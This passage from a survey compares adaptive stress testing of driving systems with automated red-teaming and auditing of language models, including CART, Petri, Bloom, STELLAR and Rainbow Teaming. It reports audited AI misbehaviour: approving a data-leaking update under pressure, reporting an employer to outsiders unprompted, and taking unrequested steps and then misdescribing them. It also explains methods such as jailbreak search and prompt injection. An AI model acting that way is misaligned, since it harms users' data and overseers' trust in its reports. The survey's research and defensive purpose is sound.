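where *n* is the number of tests so far and *f* the number of failures. It then tests the category with the highest draw. Suppose one category has failed 6 tests out of 10 and a second has failed none. If the second has had only one test, it still wins the draw about 19% of the time. After ten tests without a failure, it wins about 0.2% of the time. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 found nothing and the 13th found a failure. The program then spent 58 of the 87 tests after the initial scan on the two weakest categories.

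The main experiment covered seven models. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote all the adaptive tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all the replies, so two of the seven helped test themselves. The seeds were in three collections: 76 cases based mostly on catalogues of known threats to AI systems, 760 from benchmarks of harmful requests, and 3,254 for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The adaptive method had a higher failure rate than static replay for every model that had a baseline. The difference was 15.07 percentage points for GLM-5.2 on the harmful requests. The difference was largest for agents, where static replay found almost no failures.

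One pair of tests shows that a model can pass a test and still fail a similar one. The seed asked whether to approve a software update that would send users' data to an outside server, and the tested model said no. The adapted version described a similar update but added a deadline, a claim that the legal department had agreed, and a requirement to answer in a single line in a fixed format. In that line, the model noted that the update leaked data but still approved it.

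For the harmful requests, CART also reports average risk scores by the ability under test. A failure's score, which can reach 5, combines its severity, how widely it could do damage, how reproducible it seems and how confident the judge is. A pass scores 0. Both methods covered three abilities for all seven models. Each cell gives the adaptive score first and the static score second:

| Tested model | Judgement in specialist fields | Following the right instructions | Keeping tools within limits |
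|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.07 / 0.53 | 2.85 / 1.41 | 1.19 / 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.00 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.06 / 0.17 | 1.60 / 0.07 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.99 / 0.35 | 1.22 / 0.39 | 1.15 / 1.08 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.56 / 0.30 | 0.31 / 0.45 | 1.17 / 0.11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.87 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.52 | 0.00 / 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.01 / 0.02 | 0.22 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.08 |

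The adaptive score is lower in 8 of the 21 cells. An adaptive search moves its tests toward the failures it has found, so it can miss a weakness that the original prompts would have exposed. The two methods also differ in the number and difficulty of their tests, so the small differences in score are hard to interpret.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from learning, because CART both uses a capable model to rewrite the seeds and guides the rewriting with earlier results, while static replay does neither. A Challenger that rewrites seeds without seeing any results would be the equivalent of random testing in the driving studies. *CART* doesn't include this comparison, though it recommends one with randomly expanded test sets for future work.

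Its other experiment suggests that the failure rate depends heavily on which model is the Challenger. Kimi K2.6 was always the tested model, while each of the seven models took a turn as Challenger with each of the seven as Judge. Failure rates in the 49 adaptive runs ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%, all above the highest rate under static replay, 5.5%. Averaged over Judges, the rate was 57.8% with GPT-5.5 as the Challenger and 12.7% with Gemini. Differences between Challengers account for 73.9% of the variation in the 49 results, differences between Judges for 5.6%, and particular pairings for the rest. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from such a failure rate unless they also know which attacker was used.

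### Evaluations and audits that models write

Most attack searches start from a request that the tested model should refuse, but some failures occur without one. For example, a model may praise a bad business plan because the user seems proud of it, which researchers call sycophancy, or tell the user that it has run a check when it hasn't. To find these failures, testers need believable situations in which the model could behave badly, and they increasingly use other models to write them.

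Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025. A tester writes a seed instruction, a few sentences describing a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates the tested model's environment, writing its standing instructions, inventing tools and making up the results when the model uses them. The auditor can also roll the conversation back and try a different continuation, much as the aircraft search returned its simulator to an earlier moment. A judge then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception, sycophancy, encouraging a user's delusions and seeking power.

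In a pilot with 14 models and 111 seed instructions, some models tried to report their simulated employer's wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic varied one factor at a time and found that models reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, when the company's leaders were not involved, and when the wrongdoing was less serious. But some models tried to report a company even when it was only putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. Anthropic suspects that familiar story patterns influenced the models more than a drive to prevent harm. An attack search would not have looked for this behavior, because nobody in the simulation wanted it to happen.

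Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seed instructions to 181 and added a check for implausible behaviour by the auditor. Two auditor models ran every instruction on each tested model, producing 362 transcripts per model, and three judges scored each transcript. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It often took a step nobody had requested and then misdescribed it when the user asked. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. The scores allow comparisons between models but mean little on their own, because they depend on how many instructions could bring out a given behaviour, a number Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary".

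A tester who has noticed a behaviour may want to know how often it occurs. Bloom, which Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe, generates an evaluation for one chosen behaviour in four stages:

1. A model reads the tester's description of the behaviour, and any example transcripts, and works out what to measure.
2. It writes detailed scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
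3. Another model acts out each scenario with the tested model, playing the user and the tools.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10.

Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7. This rate averages over scenarios that Bloom itself generates, so it differs from the elicitation probability of a single prompt. In this respect it resembles an attack success rate.

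To check that the measure responds to real differences, Gupta and colleagues instructed a Claude model to show ten odd traits, one at a time, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. Bloom distinguished the two for nine traits. For the tenth, self-promotion, the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

The models that write and act out the scenarios also affect the results. For one trait, excessive pep, using GPT-5 in the third stage produced a gap of about 1 point between the instructed and the ordinary model, while using other models produced gaps of about 6. Bloom can also write lists of questions instead of conversations. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write questions to test for political bias, GPT-5's questions were mostly neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than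 any other model. A developer testing for bias might reach a different conclusion depending on which of these two sets they used.

In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). Version 3.0 came out at the same time. According to Anthropic, it incorporates Bloom and splits the auditor and the tested model into components that users can adjust independently. An add-on described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs audits inside real coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, so the tested model works with the instructions and tools it would have in actual use rather than ones the auditor invents.

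### What developers report about their own searches

Developers publish some results of their own searches in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's main tool is an automated behavioural audit with the same three roles as Petri. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party digest of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the audit runs 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, and scores roughly 30 aspects of behaviour. People still decide which situations to explore, and the models fill in the details.

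The audit results have not improved with every release. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed a similarly low level of misaligned behaviour to Opus 4.8. In July, the system card for Claude Opus 5 called it the company's "most aligned model to date" on the audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5. Because Anthropic uses its own scenarios, it can use such comparisons to notice when training has made a behaviour worse, but the scores don't show how often users would encounter that behaviour.

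The same documents report attack searches separately. For example, the June system card for Claude Sonnet 5 lists Anthropic's tests against adaptive attackers in coding, computer use and web browsing. These tests cover prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page.

OpenAI describes automated red-teaming mainly as a way to find and fix vulnerabilities. For GPT-5.6, it searched intensively for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that defeat a model's safeguards across many topics. It used the results to improve the classifiers that monitor for misuse in cyberattacks. For GPT-6 Astra, whose system card appeared in September 2026, OpenAI retested the jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new searches with its latest internal attacker models. The retests show whether old vulnerabilities have returned. The new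 searches are necessary because the earlier attackers found their prompts on other models, and a model that resists all of those prompts can still fail on ones nobody has tried.

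## What changes when the search runs over text instead of scenario parameters?

Searches for failures in driving systems mostly adjust numbers. Suppose a simulated pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second and sets off a tenth of a second later than in the previous run. The pedestrian is then 14 centimetres further back at every moment, so the smallest distance to the car usually changes by some centimetres too. Comparing the two runs shows whether an earlier or later start leads towards a collision.

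Continuous optimisers, which search over numbers like these, rely on this regularity. Some run several nearby scenarios, estimate the slope of the score and take a step along it. Evolutionary algorithms instead make small changes to a good scenario, on the assumption that the result will also be fairly good. This assumption can fail in driving, for example when a slightly easier situation leads an autopilot to carry on instead of braking, but it fails much more often in text.

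### Why one token can change everything

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, but only as a label, so token 5,001 need not resemble token 5,000, and no token lies halfway between them. Replacing one token may preserve a request's meaning or reverse it, as when "rated at least 4" becomes "rated at most 4". With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 1.2 million ways to replace a single token in a 12-token request, and the search has no slope to follow in choosing which to try.

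Researchers can still measure how similar two prompts are by converting each into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering* (Hintze, 2025) tested whether similar prompts perform similarly. Each prompt was an instruction to Llama 3.2 to find errors in short statements. One set of 1,024 prompts used a single template to list the kinds of error to look for, covering every possible combination of ten kinds. Another set of 1,000 prompts used free wording, and an algorithm chose them to be as different from each other as possible.

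Among the template prompts, performance became less similar as the distance between prompts grew, which is the pattern a continuous optimiser needs. Among the free prompts, a prompt's performance was a poor guide to that of its close neighbours, and the correlation peaked at a medium distance of about 0.3. Hintze then started from the worst prompts, moved from neighbour to neighbour, and recorded the best accuracy found. With small steps, accuracy on the template prompts rose from 0.458 to 0.61. On the free prompts it stayed near 0.086 until steps of 0.4 to 0.5 were allowed, and then reached 0.54. The correlations are better evidence than these walks, because part of the contrast between the walks comes from the design: no two free prompts were closer than 0.102, so a walk with smaller steps could not move.

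Smoothness also depends on the task. *SAGE* (2026), a study of automatic prompt improvement, estimated how far apart two prompts can be before their accuracies become unrelated. The distance was 0.66 for one task and 0.17 to 0.18 for two others. The study scored prompts by accuracy on ordinary tasks, so a search for harmful replies may behave differently.

### Progress before the first failure

In driving, the distance to a pedestrian can guide the search even while every run passes. A search over prompts gets no such guidance when a chatbot declines a thousand different prompts with almost the same sentence. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025), which concerns ordinary software, describes this problem as neutrality, in which the search moves across a plateau where mutations change the test but not its score.

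Asking the judge to score replies instead of just passing or failing them helps if the replies differ in some relevant way, such as when a refusal still gives away part of an answer. If they don't, testers with access to the model's internals can compute the probability that the reply opens by agreeing to the request. This probability might rise from one in a billion to one in a million while every sampled reply is still a refusal, so it can guide the search long before the first failure.

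Some attack searches combine that score with gradients. A gradient shows how the score would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a token inside the model. Replacing a token changes those numbers by much more, so the gradient only roughly predicts the effect. The program therefore uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, tries them on the model and keeps the best. GCG, one of the attacks compared in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), adds a string of tokens to a prompt and improves that string this way. The method needs the model's internal weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems. Its score is also higher for replies that open agreeably, and these may contain nothing harmful.

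Searches that revise prompts with an attacker model avoid single-token changes. The attacker model acts as the mutation operator and can rewrite a whole sentence while keeping its intent, so the search can make large jumps without producing nonsense. However, the tester gives up control over the size of the jumps, because a model cannot precisely follow an instruction such as "change this half as much". The landscape is still not smooth. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied searches in which language models write and improve algorithms, across six tasks and six models, and found many separate peaks with rugged ground between them.

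### STELLAR: a request as a list of numbers

Hintze's template prompts suggest another approach, in which a few features describe the text and the search changes only those. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this, developed at BMW and the Technical University of Munich. The tool runs the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II on OpenSBT, a framework built for testing driving systems. It replaces the driving system with an application that uses a language model, such as an in-car assistant that finds restaurants.

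The features cover content (the type of venue, the cuisine, the rating), style (politeness, slang, how indirectly the user asks) and disturbances such as missing words, filler words or a word misheard as one that sounds the same. Each feature has a short list of values. The program converts each value to a number by dividing its position in the list, counted from zero, by the length of the list, so nearby numbers stand for similar requests. If the possible ratings are 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, a rating of 4 is in position 1 and becomes 1/4 = 0.25, while 4.5 becomes 0.5.

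Venue types have no natural order, so the numbers that represent them, such as 0 for hospital, 1 for bar and 2 for restaurant, are arbitrary. An optimiser that treated these numbers as quantities would place a bar between a hospital and a restaurant. STELLAR therefore uses different operators for ordered and unordered features. Crossover produces new values for ordered features based on the distance between the parents' values, but only swaps the values of unordered ones. For example, an Italian restaurant rated 4 and a German bar rated 5 can exchange cuisines, which gives a German restaurant rated 4 and an Italian bar rated 5. Mutation might then turn the restaurant into a bakery.

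Each new list of numbers goes through the following steps:

1. The program converts the numbers back into feature values and removes combinations that make no sense, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop.
2. It inserts the values into a template, along with example requests.
3. A language model writes the request, in at most 12 words for the navigation assistant.
4. The application answers, and the program scores the answer.

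Two experts reviewed 50 navigation requests written in this way and on average considered 93.5% of them valid.

Each test has two scores. For the first, a judge grades the reply on relevance, directness and helpfulness about the next step, weighted 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. The second comes from a formula that compares the venues returned with the venue requested. If the user asked for an Italian restaurant, one with the wrong rating scores better than a hospital. The test fails if either score is below 0.75. Both scores can fall gradually before that point, much as robustness does for a parking car.

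Sorokin and colleagues used STELLAR to test six language models with malicious questions, and to test two navigation assistants, one open and one from BMW. The baselines were random combinations of features, combinatorial testing that covers every combination of values for any four features, and, for the safety tests, an existing tool called ASTRAL. Testing all 11.7 million combinations for the navigation assistant would take almost two years at five seconds each. In searches of two or three hours, STELLAR found up to 4.3 times as many failures as the baselines, and 2.5 times as many on average.

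A BMW tester with seven years of experience then looked at nine types of failure from the company's own assistant and considered all of them realistic. Two were new to the tester. In one, a disturbed request made the assistant misunderstand a place name, and in the other the assistant gave the driver technical instructions meant for its own software.

Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, repeated the comparison with newer models and added assistants that operate a car's windows, lights and heating. The follow-up mainly introduces a version that rewards varied failures, but it also reports the original STELLAR. These are the average numbers of failures in two hours when GPT-4o was the underlying model:

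| Application | STELLAR | Combinatorial testing | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious questions | 216 | 79 | 77 |
| Navigation, open system | 47 | 22 | 22 |
| Navigation, BMW system | 152 | 97 | 103 |
| Car control, open system | 82 | 61 | 19 |

In BMW's car-control prototype, guided search found significantly more failures than the baselines with GPT-4o, but not with GPT-5 or Kimi K2 Thinking. Encoding text as features therefore doesn't guarantee a signal that guides the search toward failures. The encoding also limits what the search can find. If a particular phrasing causes a failure and no feature corresponds to it, the search will find the failure only if the model writing the text happens to use that phrasing.

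### Adaptive stress testing of a model that drives

The two fields overlap when a language model does the driving. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) tested models that read a description of motorway traffic and choose one of five actions, such as accelerating or merging left. The researchers froze the traffic at one moment and used adaptive stress testing to change the description.

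The adversary could choose a cautious or an aggressive driving instruction and hide up to three of the four kinds of sensor data. It could also remove the examples of good driving, add noise or shuffle the order of the details, in any combination. With 2 instructions, 15 combinations of sensor data and three on/off choices, there were 2 × 15 × 8 = 240 possible settings. The adversary used Monte Carlo tree search, the method from the aircraft study, to choose which ones to try.

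The model answered five times for each new setting. One score was the entropy of these answers, scaled from 0 when all five agreed to 1 when all five differed. Three answers for accelerating and two for slowing down give 0.42. The adversary's reward was the increase in this score since the previous setting, so the rewards along a path add up to the score of its last setting. This gives the search a signal well before anything crashes, but the score measures disagreement rather than danger, so a model that chooses to accelerate into the next car all five times scores 0. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore also tried a score based on how badly the chosen actions turned out in the simulator, which requires a way to evaluate those outcomes.

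Chakraborty and colleagues built search trees for 20 traffic situations. In the full trees guided by entropy, Llama 3.2 3B gave more than two different answers in 61% of the settings visited, Dolphin 3.0 8B in 53% and Qwen 3 8B in 24%. Trees limited to about a quarter of the settings gave similar shares, which were 61%, 51% and 27% for the shallow version. They take this as a sign that a partial search characterises a model well. The similarity is weaker evidence for the tree search, because a randomly chosen quarter should also produce about the same shares. A search that was good at finding unstable settings would have produced clearly higher shares.

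The reward also lacks the term that steers adaptive stress testing toward *probable* failures. The adversary receives no penalty for making all but one sensor fail, even if this almost never happens on a real car. Chakraborty and colleagues note that testers could add a penalty for unlikely sensor failures. An engineer could base that penalty on maintenance records. No comparable record exists for the wording of the prompt, although here the developer writes the template and can keep the details in a fixed order.

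### Collision checks and judges

A simulator detects a collision between two vehicles by comparing their positions and shapes. This check is much more objective than a judge's opinion of a chatbot's reply. Test results can still vary because the simulated events can differ, although the computer recognises a collision when one occurs. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes how the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next, or give different results in different simulators, and gives priority to failures on which simulators agree. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the scenarios run in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, were potentially unstable. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) reports that physics calculations, image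 rendering and parallel processes can all contribute to this variation.

A judge can be wrong about whether an output is a failure. Sorokin and colleagues compared candidate judges with human labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's alarms that are correct with the share of real failures it catches. If the two shares are equal, an F1 of 0.79 means that about one alarm in five is false and the judge misses about one failure in five.

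| Judge | Safety, yes or no | Safety, graded | Navigation | Car control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.76 | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

DeepSeek-V3 gives the best yes-or-no verdicts on safety but would be a poor guide for a search, because a search needs grades. The high scores for car control are for judging a simple question, whether the reply clearly confirms what the user asked for. A program checks whether the right window opened by comparing the car's state with the request, so the judge doesn't have to. When a language model's actions have measurable effects, testers can again use a check much like the one for collisions.

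*ASPI* (2026), a study of agents that encounter hidden instructions, supports the same conclusion. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between people and a model judge was 0.905 on whether an attack had succeeded and 0.540 on how useful the agent had been. People agreed with each other no better than 0.775 on the first question and 0.505 on the second, so some of the error comes from the questions rather than the judge.

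"Harmful" is a particularly unclear criterion. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automatic evaluators to the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models. One of the researchers had labelled 4.2% of the Llama 2 replies and 5.0% of the Llama 3 replies as harmful. The evaluators' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two evaluators differed on which model was more vulnerable. One of these, OpenAI's moderation tool, flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the researcher had not labelled harmful. Of those, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The success rate also depends on the scoring rule. When one judge graded replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

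A search makes such errors more serious because it looks for replies that the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand. That rate hardly matters for a single reply, but an attack that makes 10,000 attempts and stops at the first flagged reply will almost certainly appear to succeed, even if the model never says anything harmful.

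*A Coin Flip for Safety* used people's labels for 6,642 replies to attacks, all of which a judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22% (the paper attaches the percentages to the wrong counts). On a balanced selection of these replies, four other judges were right only slightly more often than chance. They would score better in an ordinary run, which includes plain refusals that any judge recognises, but a search reports only the flagged replies. In one comparison, the attack that made thousands of attempts had the highest reported success rate and the lowest rate after correction for false alarms.

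Adding more judges only partly solves the problem. In *REPRO* (2026), three judges agreed on 80% of replies, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The latter paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. Multiplying the success rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirm corrects for false alarms but not for missed failures.

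In STELLAR's tests on malicious questions, GPT-4o-mini both guided the search and gave the final verdict, though with differently worded prompts. Some of the extra failures may therefore be replies that this judge tends to misclassify. The navigation results are less likely to be affected, since part of their score comes from comparing venues directly.

### Which driving methods carry over

Tree search needs the least adaptation. It needs only a list of choices and a reward, so the choices can be prompt settings. The aircraft study already used it on random seeds, which, like tokens, have no meaningful order. Seed 501 produces disturbances unrelated to those of seed 500. Evolutionary search works on text if someone has encoded the text as features or if a language model makes the mutations. Methods that estimate slopes work on text only with access to the model's internals, and then only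 to shortlist candidates. Formal requirements and their robustness scores remain usable where the reply leads to a measurable action, such as closing a window.

Failures are harder to replay when the search runs over text. A list of seeds reproduces an aircraft encounter exactly, but STELLAR's list of features can produce a different sentence the next time. Testers therefore have to store the sentence itself, and even then the model's answer may vary.

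The probability term in adaptive stress testing is the hardest part to transfer to text. In the crossing study, a bell curve gave each pedestrian movement a rough probability. STELLAR doesn't estimate how likely a user is to make a given request, such as a slangy one for a German bakery, so a bizarre request and an everyday one count the same if both make the assistant fail. The prompt probabilities in *ASTPrompter* come from the tested model, not from users, so they don't measure how likely a user is to write a given prompt.

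## How is a search kept from finding the same failure again and again?

If a search is rewarded only for finding failures, repeating a known failure earns as much reward as finding a new one and is usually easier. Tree search and evolutionary search both favour whatever has scored well so far, so they use much of their search budget on variations of the first failure they can produce reliably.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of this problem from a simulated crossing with two cars and two pedestrians. A failure meant the leading car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the car behind. A search for 25 failures using adaptive stress testing returned 25 of the same type, caused by the pedestrian. Typically, the leading car had stopped well before the crossing, and a pedestrian then walked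 up to it. No driving software could prevent that, and an engineer learns about as much from one such case as from 25.

Attacker models trained by reinforcement learning collapse in a similar way, and a made-up example shows why. Suppose an attacker knows two kinds of prompt: A succeeds 90% of the time and B succeeds 80% of the time. If the attacker uses A with probability *a*, its expected reward is

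$$0.9a + 0.8(1-a) = 0.8 + 0.1a$$

This is highest at *a* = 1, so the best possible attacker never uses B, although B works four times out of five. The usual penalty of weight λ for drifting away from the starting model only partly prevents this. If A and B were equally common at the start, the best attacker under this penalty uses A $e^{0.1/\lambda}$ times as often as B, which is 2.7 times for λ = 0.1 but about 22,000 times for λ = 0.01. A weak penalty therefore hardly prevents the collapse. With the weakest penalty that Perez and colleagues tried, most of the attacker's questions were about being invisible.

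Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, measured the loss of variety during reinforcement learning. They sorted prompts by 14 kinds of harm and 11 styles of attack, giving 154 combinations. Their attacker's prompts against Gemma-2-9B covered 69% of the combinations before reinforcement learning and 58% after ordinary reinforcement learning, even though the attacker had trained on thousands of further attempts.

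### Paying for dissimilar failures

One remedy is to pay more for a failure that differs from those already found. Corso, Du and colleagues replaced the fixed reward for a failure with

$$\frac{\gamma}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D(\tau,\tau_i)$$

Here τ is the path of the new run, the τ<sub>*i*</sub> are the paths of the *m* best failures so far, and *D* is the average distance between two paths. To compute *D*, the program cuts both paths into the same number of segments and compares their average positions in each segment. The constant γ sets how much weight *D* gets.

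Suppose a familiar failure loses 3 points because its disturbances are somewhat improbable, and its path lies 0.3 metres from the stored ones on average. A new kind of failure loses 8 points, and its path lies 5.5 metres away. If γ is the weight on distance, the new failure scores higher when 5.5γ − 8 is greater than 0.3γ − 3, which happens when γ is above about 0.96. The search therefore no longer looks only for the most probable failure, and a large γ can give very improbable failures high scores just because they are different.

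With this reward and the same number of iterations, the search again returned 25 failures. A pedestrian caused 15 of them, the leading car braked too little in 4, and the second car followed too closely in 6. The last two types point to possible faults in the driving software, and the search with the ordinary reward had found neither.

Corso and colleagues also tried to exclude the useless failures. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of rules that defines safe distances and how a road user must react when a distance becomes unsafe. With their modified reward, a collision counted only if the car had broken these rules for more than a chosen share of the run. In a test with one pedestrian, the car was blameless in most collisions found with the ordinary reward. With the modified reward, it had broken the rules in every collision, and in most of them for over a quarter of the run. The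 modified reward removes one known type of failure but doesn't encourage variety among the rest. They left combining the two rewards for future work.

Hong and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models in 2024 with a novelty reward, or curiosity reward. A prompt gets a bonus if it shares few word sequences with earlier prompts, or if its embedding is far from theirs. As prompts of kind A accumulate, the bonus for another one shrinks until a prompt of kind B gets a higher total reward. In 2025, Lee and colleagues applied a training method called GFlowNets to red-teaming. It trains the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, rather than to maximize reward. In the example above, the attacker would use A 53% of the time and B 47%.

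Wang and colleagues object that distance in wording or embedding poorly measures difference in strategy, because an attacker could collect novelty bonuses indefinitely by rewording one trick. They instead specify the differences that matter before the search starts, which is also the basis of quality-diversity search.

### MAP-Elites on a small grid

Quality-diversity search keeps the best test found in each of many cells. Its most common form is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. For example, a tester might use it on a lane-keeping system, which is software that steers a car along a road. The tester divides two features of the road, the sharpness of its tightest bend and its number of bends, into three ranges each, which gives a grid of nine cells. Each test's score is the smallest margin between the car's centre and the edge of its lane during the run. The search looks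 for low scores, and a negative score is a failure.

The search begins with two roads. Road A has two gentle bends and a margin of 0.9 metres. Road B has four bends, one of them tight, and a margin of 0.3 metres. Each step then picks a stored road at random, changes it slightly, simulates the result and compares it only with the road in the same cell:

1. A mutation of A still has two gentle bends, but the margin is 0.6 metres. It belongs in A's cell and scores better, so it replaces A.
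2. A mutation of B has five bends, and the car leaves its lane by 0.2 metres. The cell is empty, so the program stores this failure.
3. A mutation of the failing road has five bends of medium sharpness and a margin of 0.5 metres. This cell is also empty, so the program stores the road although its parent scored better.
4. Another mutation of the failing road stays in its parent's cell, with a margin of 0.1 metres. The stored road is better, so the program discards the new one.

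The grid now looks like this, with margins in metres:

| Tightest bend | 1–2 bends | 3–4 bends | 5 or more bends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.6 | empty | empty |
| Medium | empty | empty | 0.5 |
| Tight | empty | 0.3 | −0.2 |

An ordinary optimiser would probably have discarded the step 3 road. MAP-Elites keeps it and is as likely to mutate it next as any other stored road, so the search may still find a failure on roads of medium sharpness. The failing road occupies only one cell, so it cannot displace roads in other cells. But the search can waste simulations on mutations that land in that cell, as in step 4.

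### DeepHyperion

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) applied MAP-Elites to a lane-keeping neural network in the BeamNG driving simulator. To find suitable features, the four researchers labelled 440 generated roads by eye and looked for formulas that matched their labels. They chose the tightest radius, the number of turns and the range of compass directions, which correlated moderately with the labels (0.58 to 0.66). They added two measures of how the car drove, the variation in its steering angle and its average distance from the centre of the lane.

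DeepHyperion searched for ten hours with each of five pairs of features. It found 140 to 213 failures per run on average, depending on the pair, while DeepJanus, a search tool that already rewards distance between its tests, found about 5. DeepJanus looks for pairs of similar roads on either side of the boundary between success and failure, so a count of failures is not the best measure of its performance.

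The number of cells that contained a failure depended strongly on the features. It was 53 on average for the pair of driving measures and as low as about 10 for another pair. Part of this difference may come from using average lane position as a feature. The score already depends on how far the car strays from the centre of its lane, so neighbouring cells may contain the same fault at different severities.

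In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues used DeepHyperion to generate roads in two simulators. They grouped similar roads into cells to avoid reporting the same failure repeatedly, then ran the roads from each simulator in the other. They counted a failure only if it occurred in both.

### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, were the first to use quality-diversity search to find attacks on language models. Their grid combines ten categories of risk, such as fraud or self-harm, with ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling, and stores one prompt in each of the 100 cells.

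The program picks a stored prompt at random and chooses a destination cell, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly. A language model rewrites the prompt, once to fit the cell's risk category and once to fit its style. The tested model answers the new prompt, and a judge compares that answer with the model's answer to the prompt already in the cell. The prompt that drew the more unsafe answer stays in the cell.

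Moving prompts between cells helps because a trick that works for one kind of crime may need only a small change to work for another. Two simplified versions of the method did worse, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that changed prompts only within their own cells.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the stored prompts produced unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% produced them from two less resistant models. These percentages cover only the best prompt in each cell, so they don't show how often an average attempt succeeded.

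Prompts in cells with different labels can still be nearly identical, so the program discards a rewritten prompt that resembles its parent too closely. This filter removed about 24% of the rewritten prompts. Without it, the success rate was 99% instead of 92%, but a measure of overlap in wording was 0.79 instead of 0.42, because the search had copied a few effective prompts into many cells. A developer who looked only at the success rate and the filled grid would have preferred this less informative result.

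Samvelyan and colleagues then trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the prompts from 12 archives. On prompts from three archives not used in the training, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the retrained model, the success rate reached 39%. The archives were varied enough to protect the model against similar prompts, but a new search could still find others that worked.

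### Larger archives and specialised attackers

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) changed two parts of this design. Each cell keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold, so the search has more prompts to mutate. The judge also gives each answer a probability of being unsafe instead of comparing answers in pairs. This makes it practical to evaluate many prompts at once, whereas comparing each new prompt with every prompt in a full cell would be slow. Samvelyan and colleagues had chosen comparisons because judges agree with people more often that way, and because a score can reach its maximum and then no longer distinguish good prompts from better ones.

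On Ministral-8B, Rainbow Teaming stored 100 prompts, while RainbowPlus collected 10,418 on average, or about 100 for each of the grid's 100 cells. Prompts in the same cell count as one kind. The reported diversity of the two methods was similar, but Dang and colleagues computed it for a version of RainbowPlus that keeps only the best prompt in each cell, because the calculation is too slow for the full collection. It is therefore unclear how much the other ten thousand prompts add.

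Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming, the method of Wang and colleagues, trains attacker models instead of collecting prompts. Four attackers each specialise in some of the 11 styles. At each step, the program gives an attacker a kind of harm and a style to aim for. The reward is the product of the probabilities that the answer is unsafe, that it belongs to the requested kind of harm and that the prompt has the requested style. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the reward is 0.65. If the attacker reuses the same prompt when given another style, the last probability might be 0.05, which would lower the reward to 0.04 and discourage the attacker from repeating prompts that worked before.

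The following table shows the share of the 154 combinations that each method covered:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
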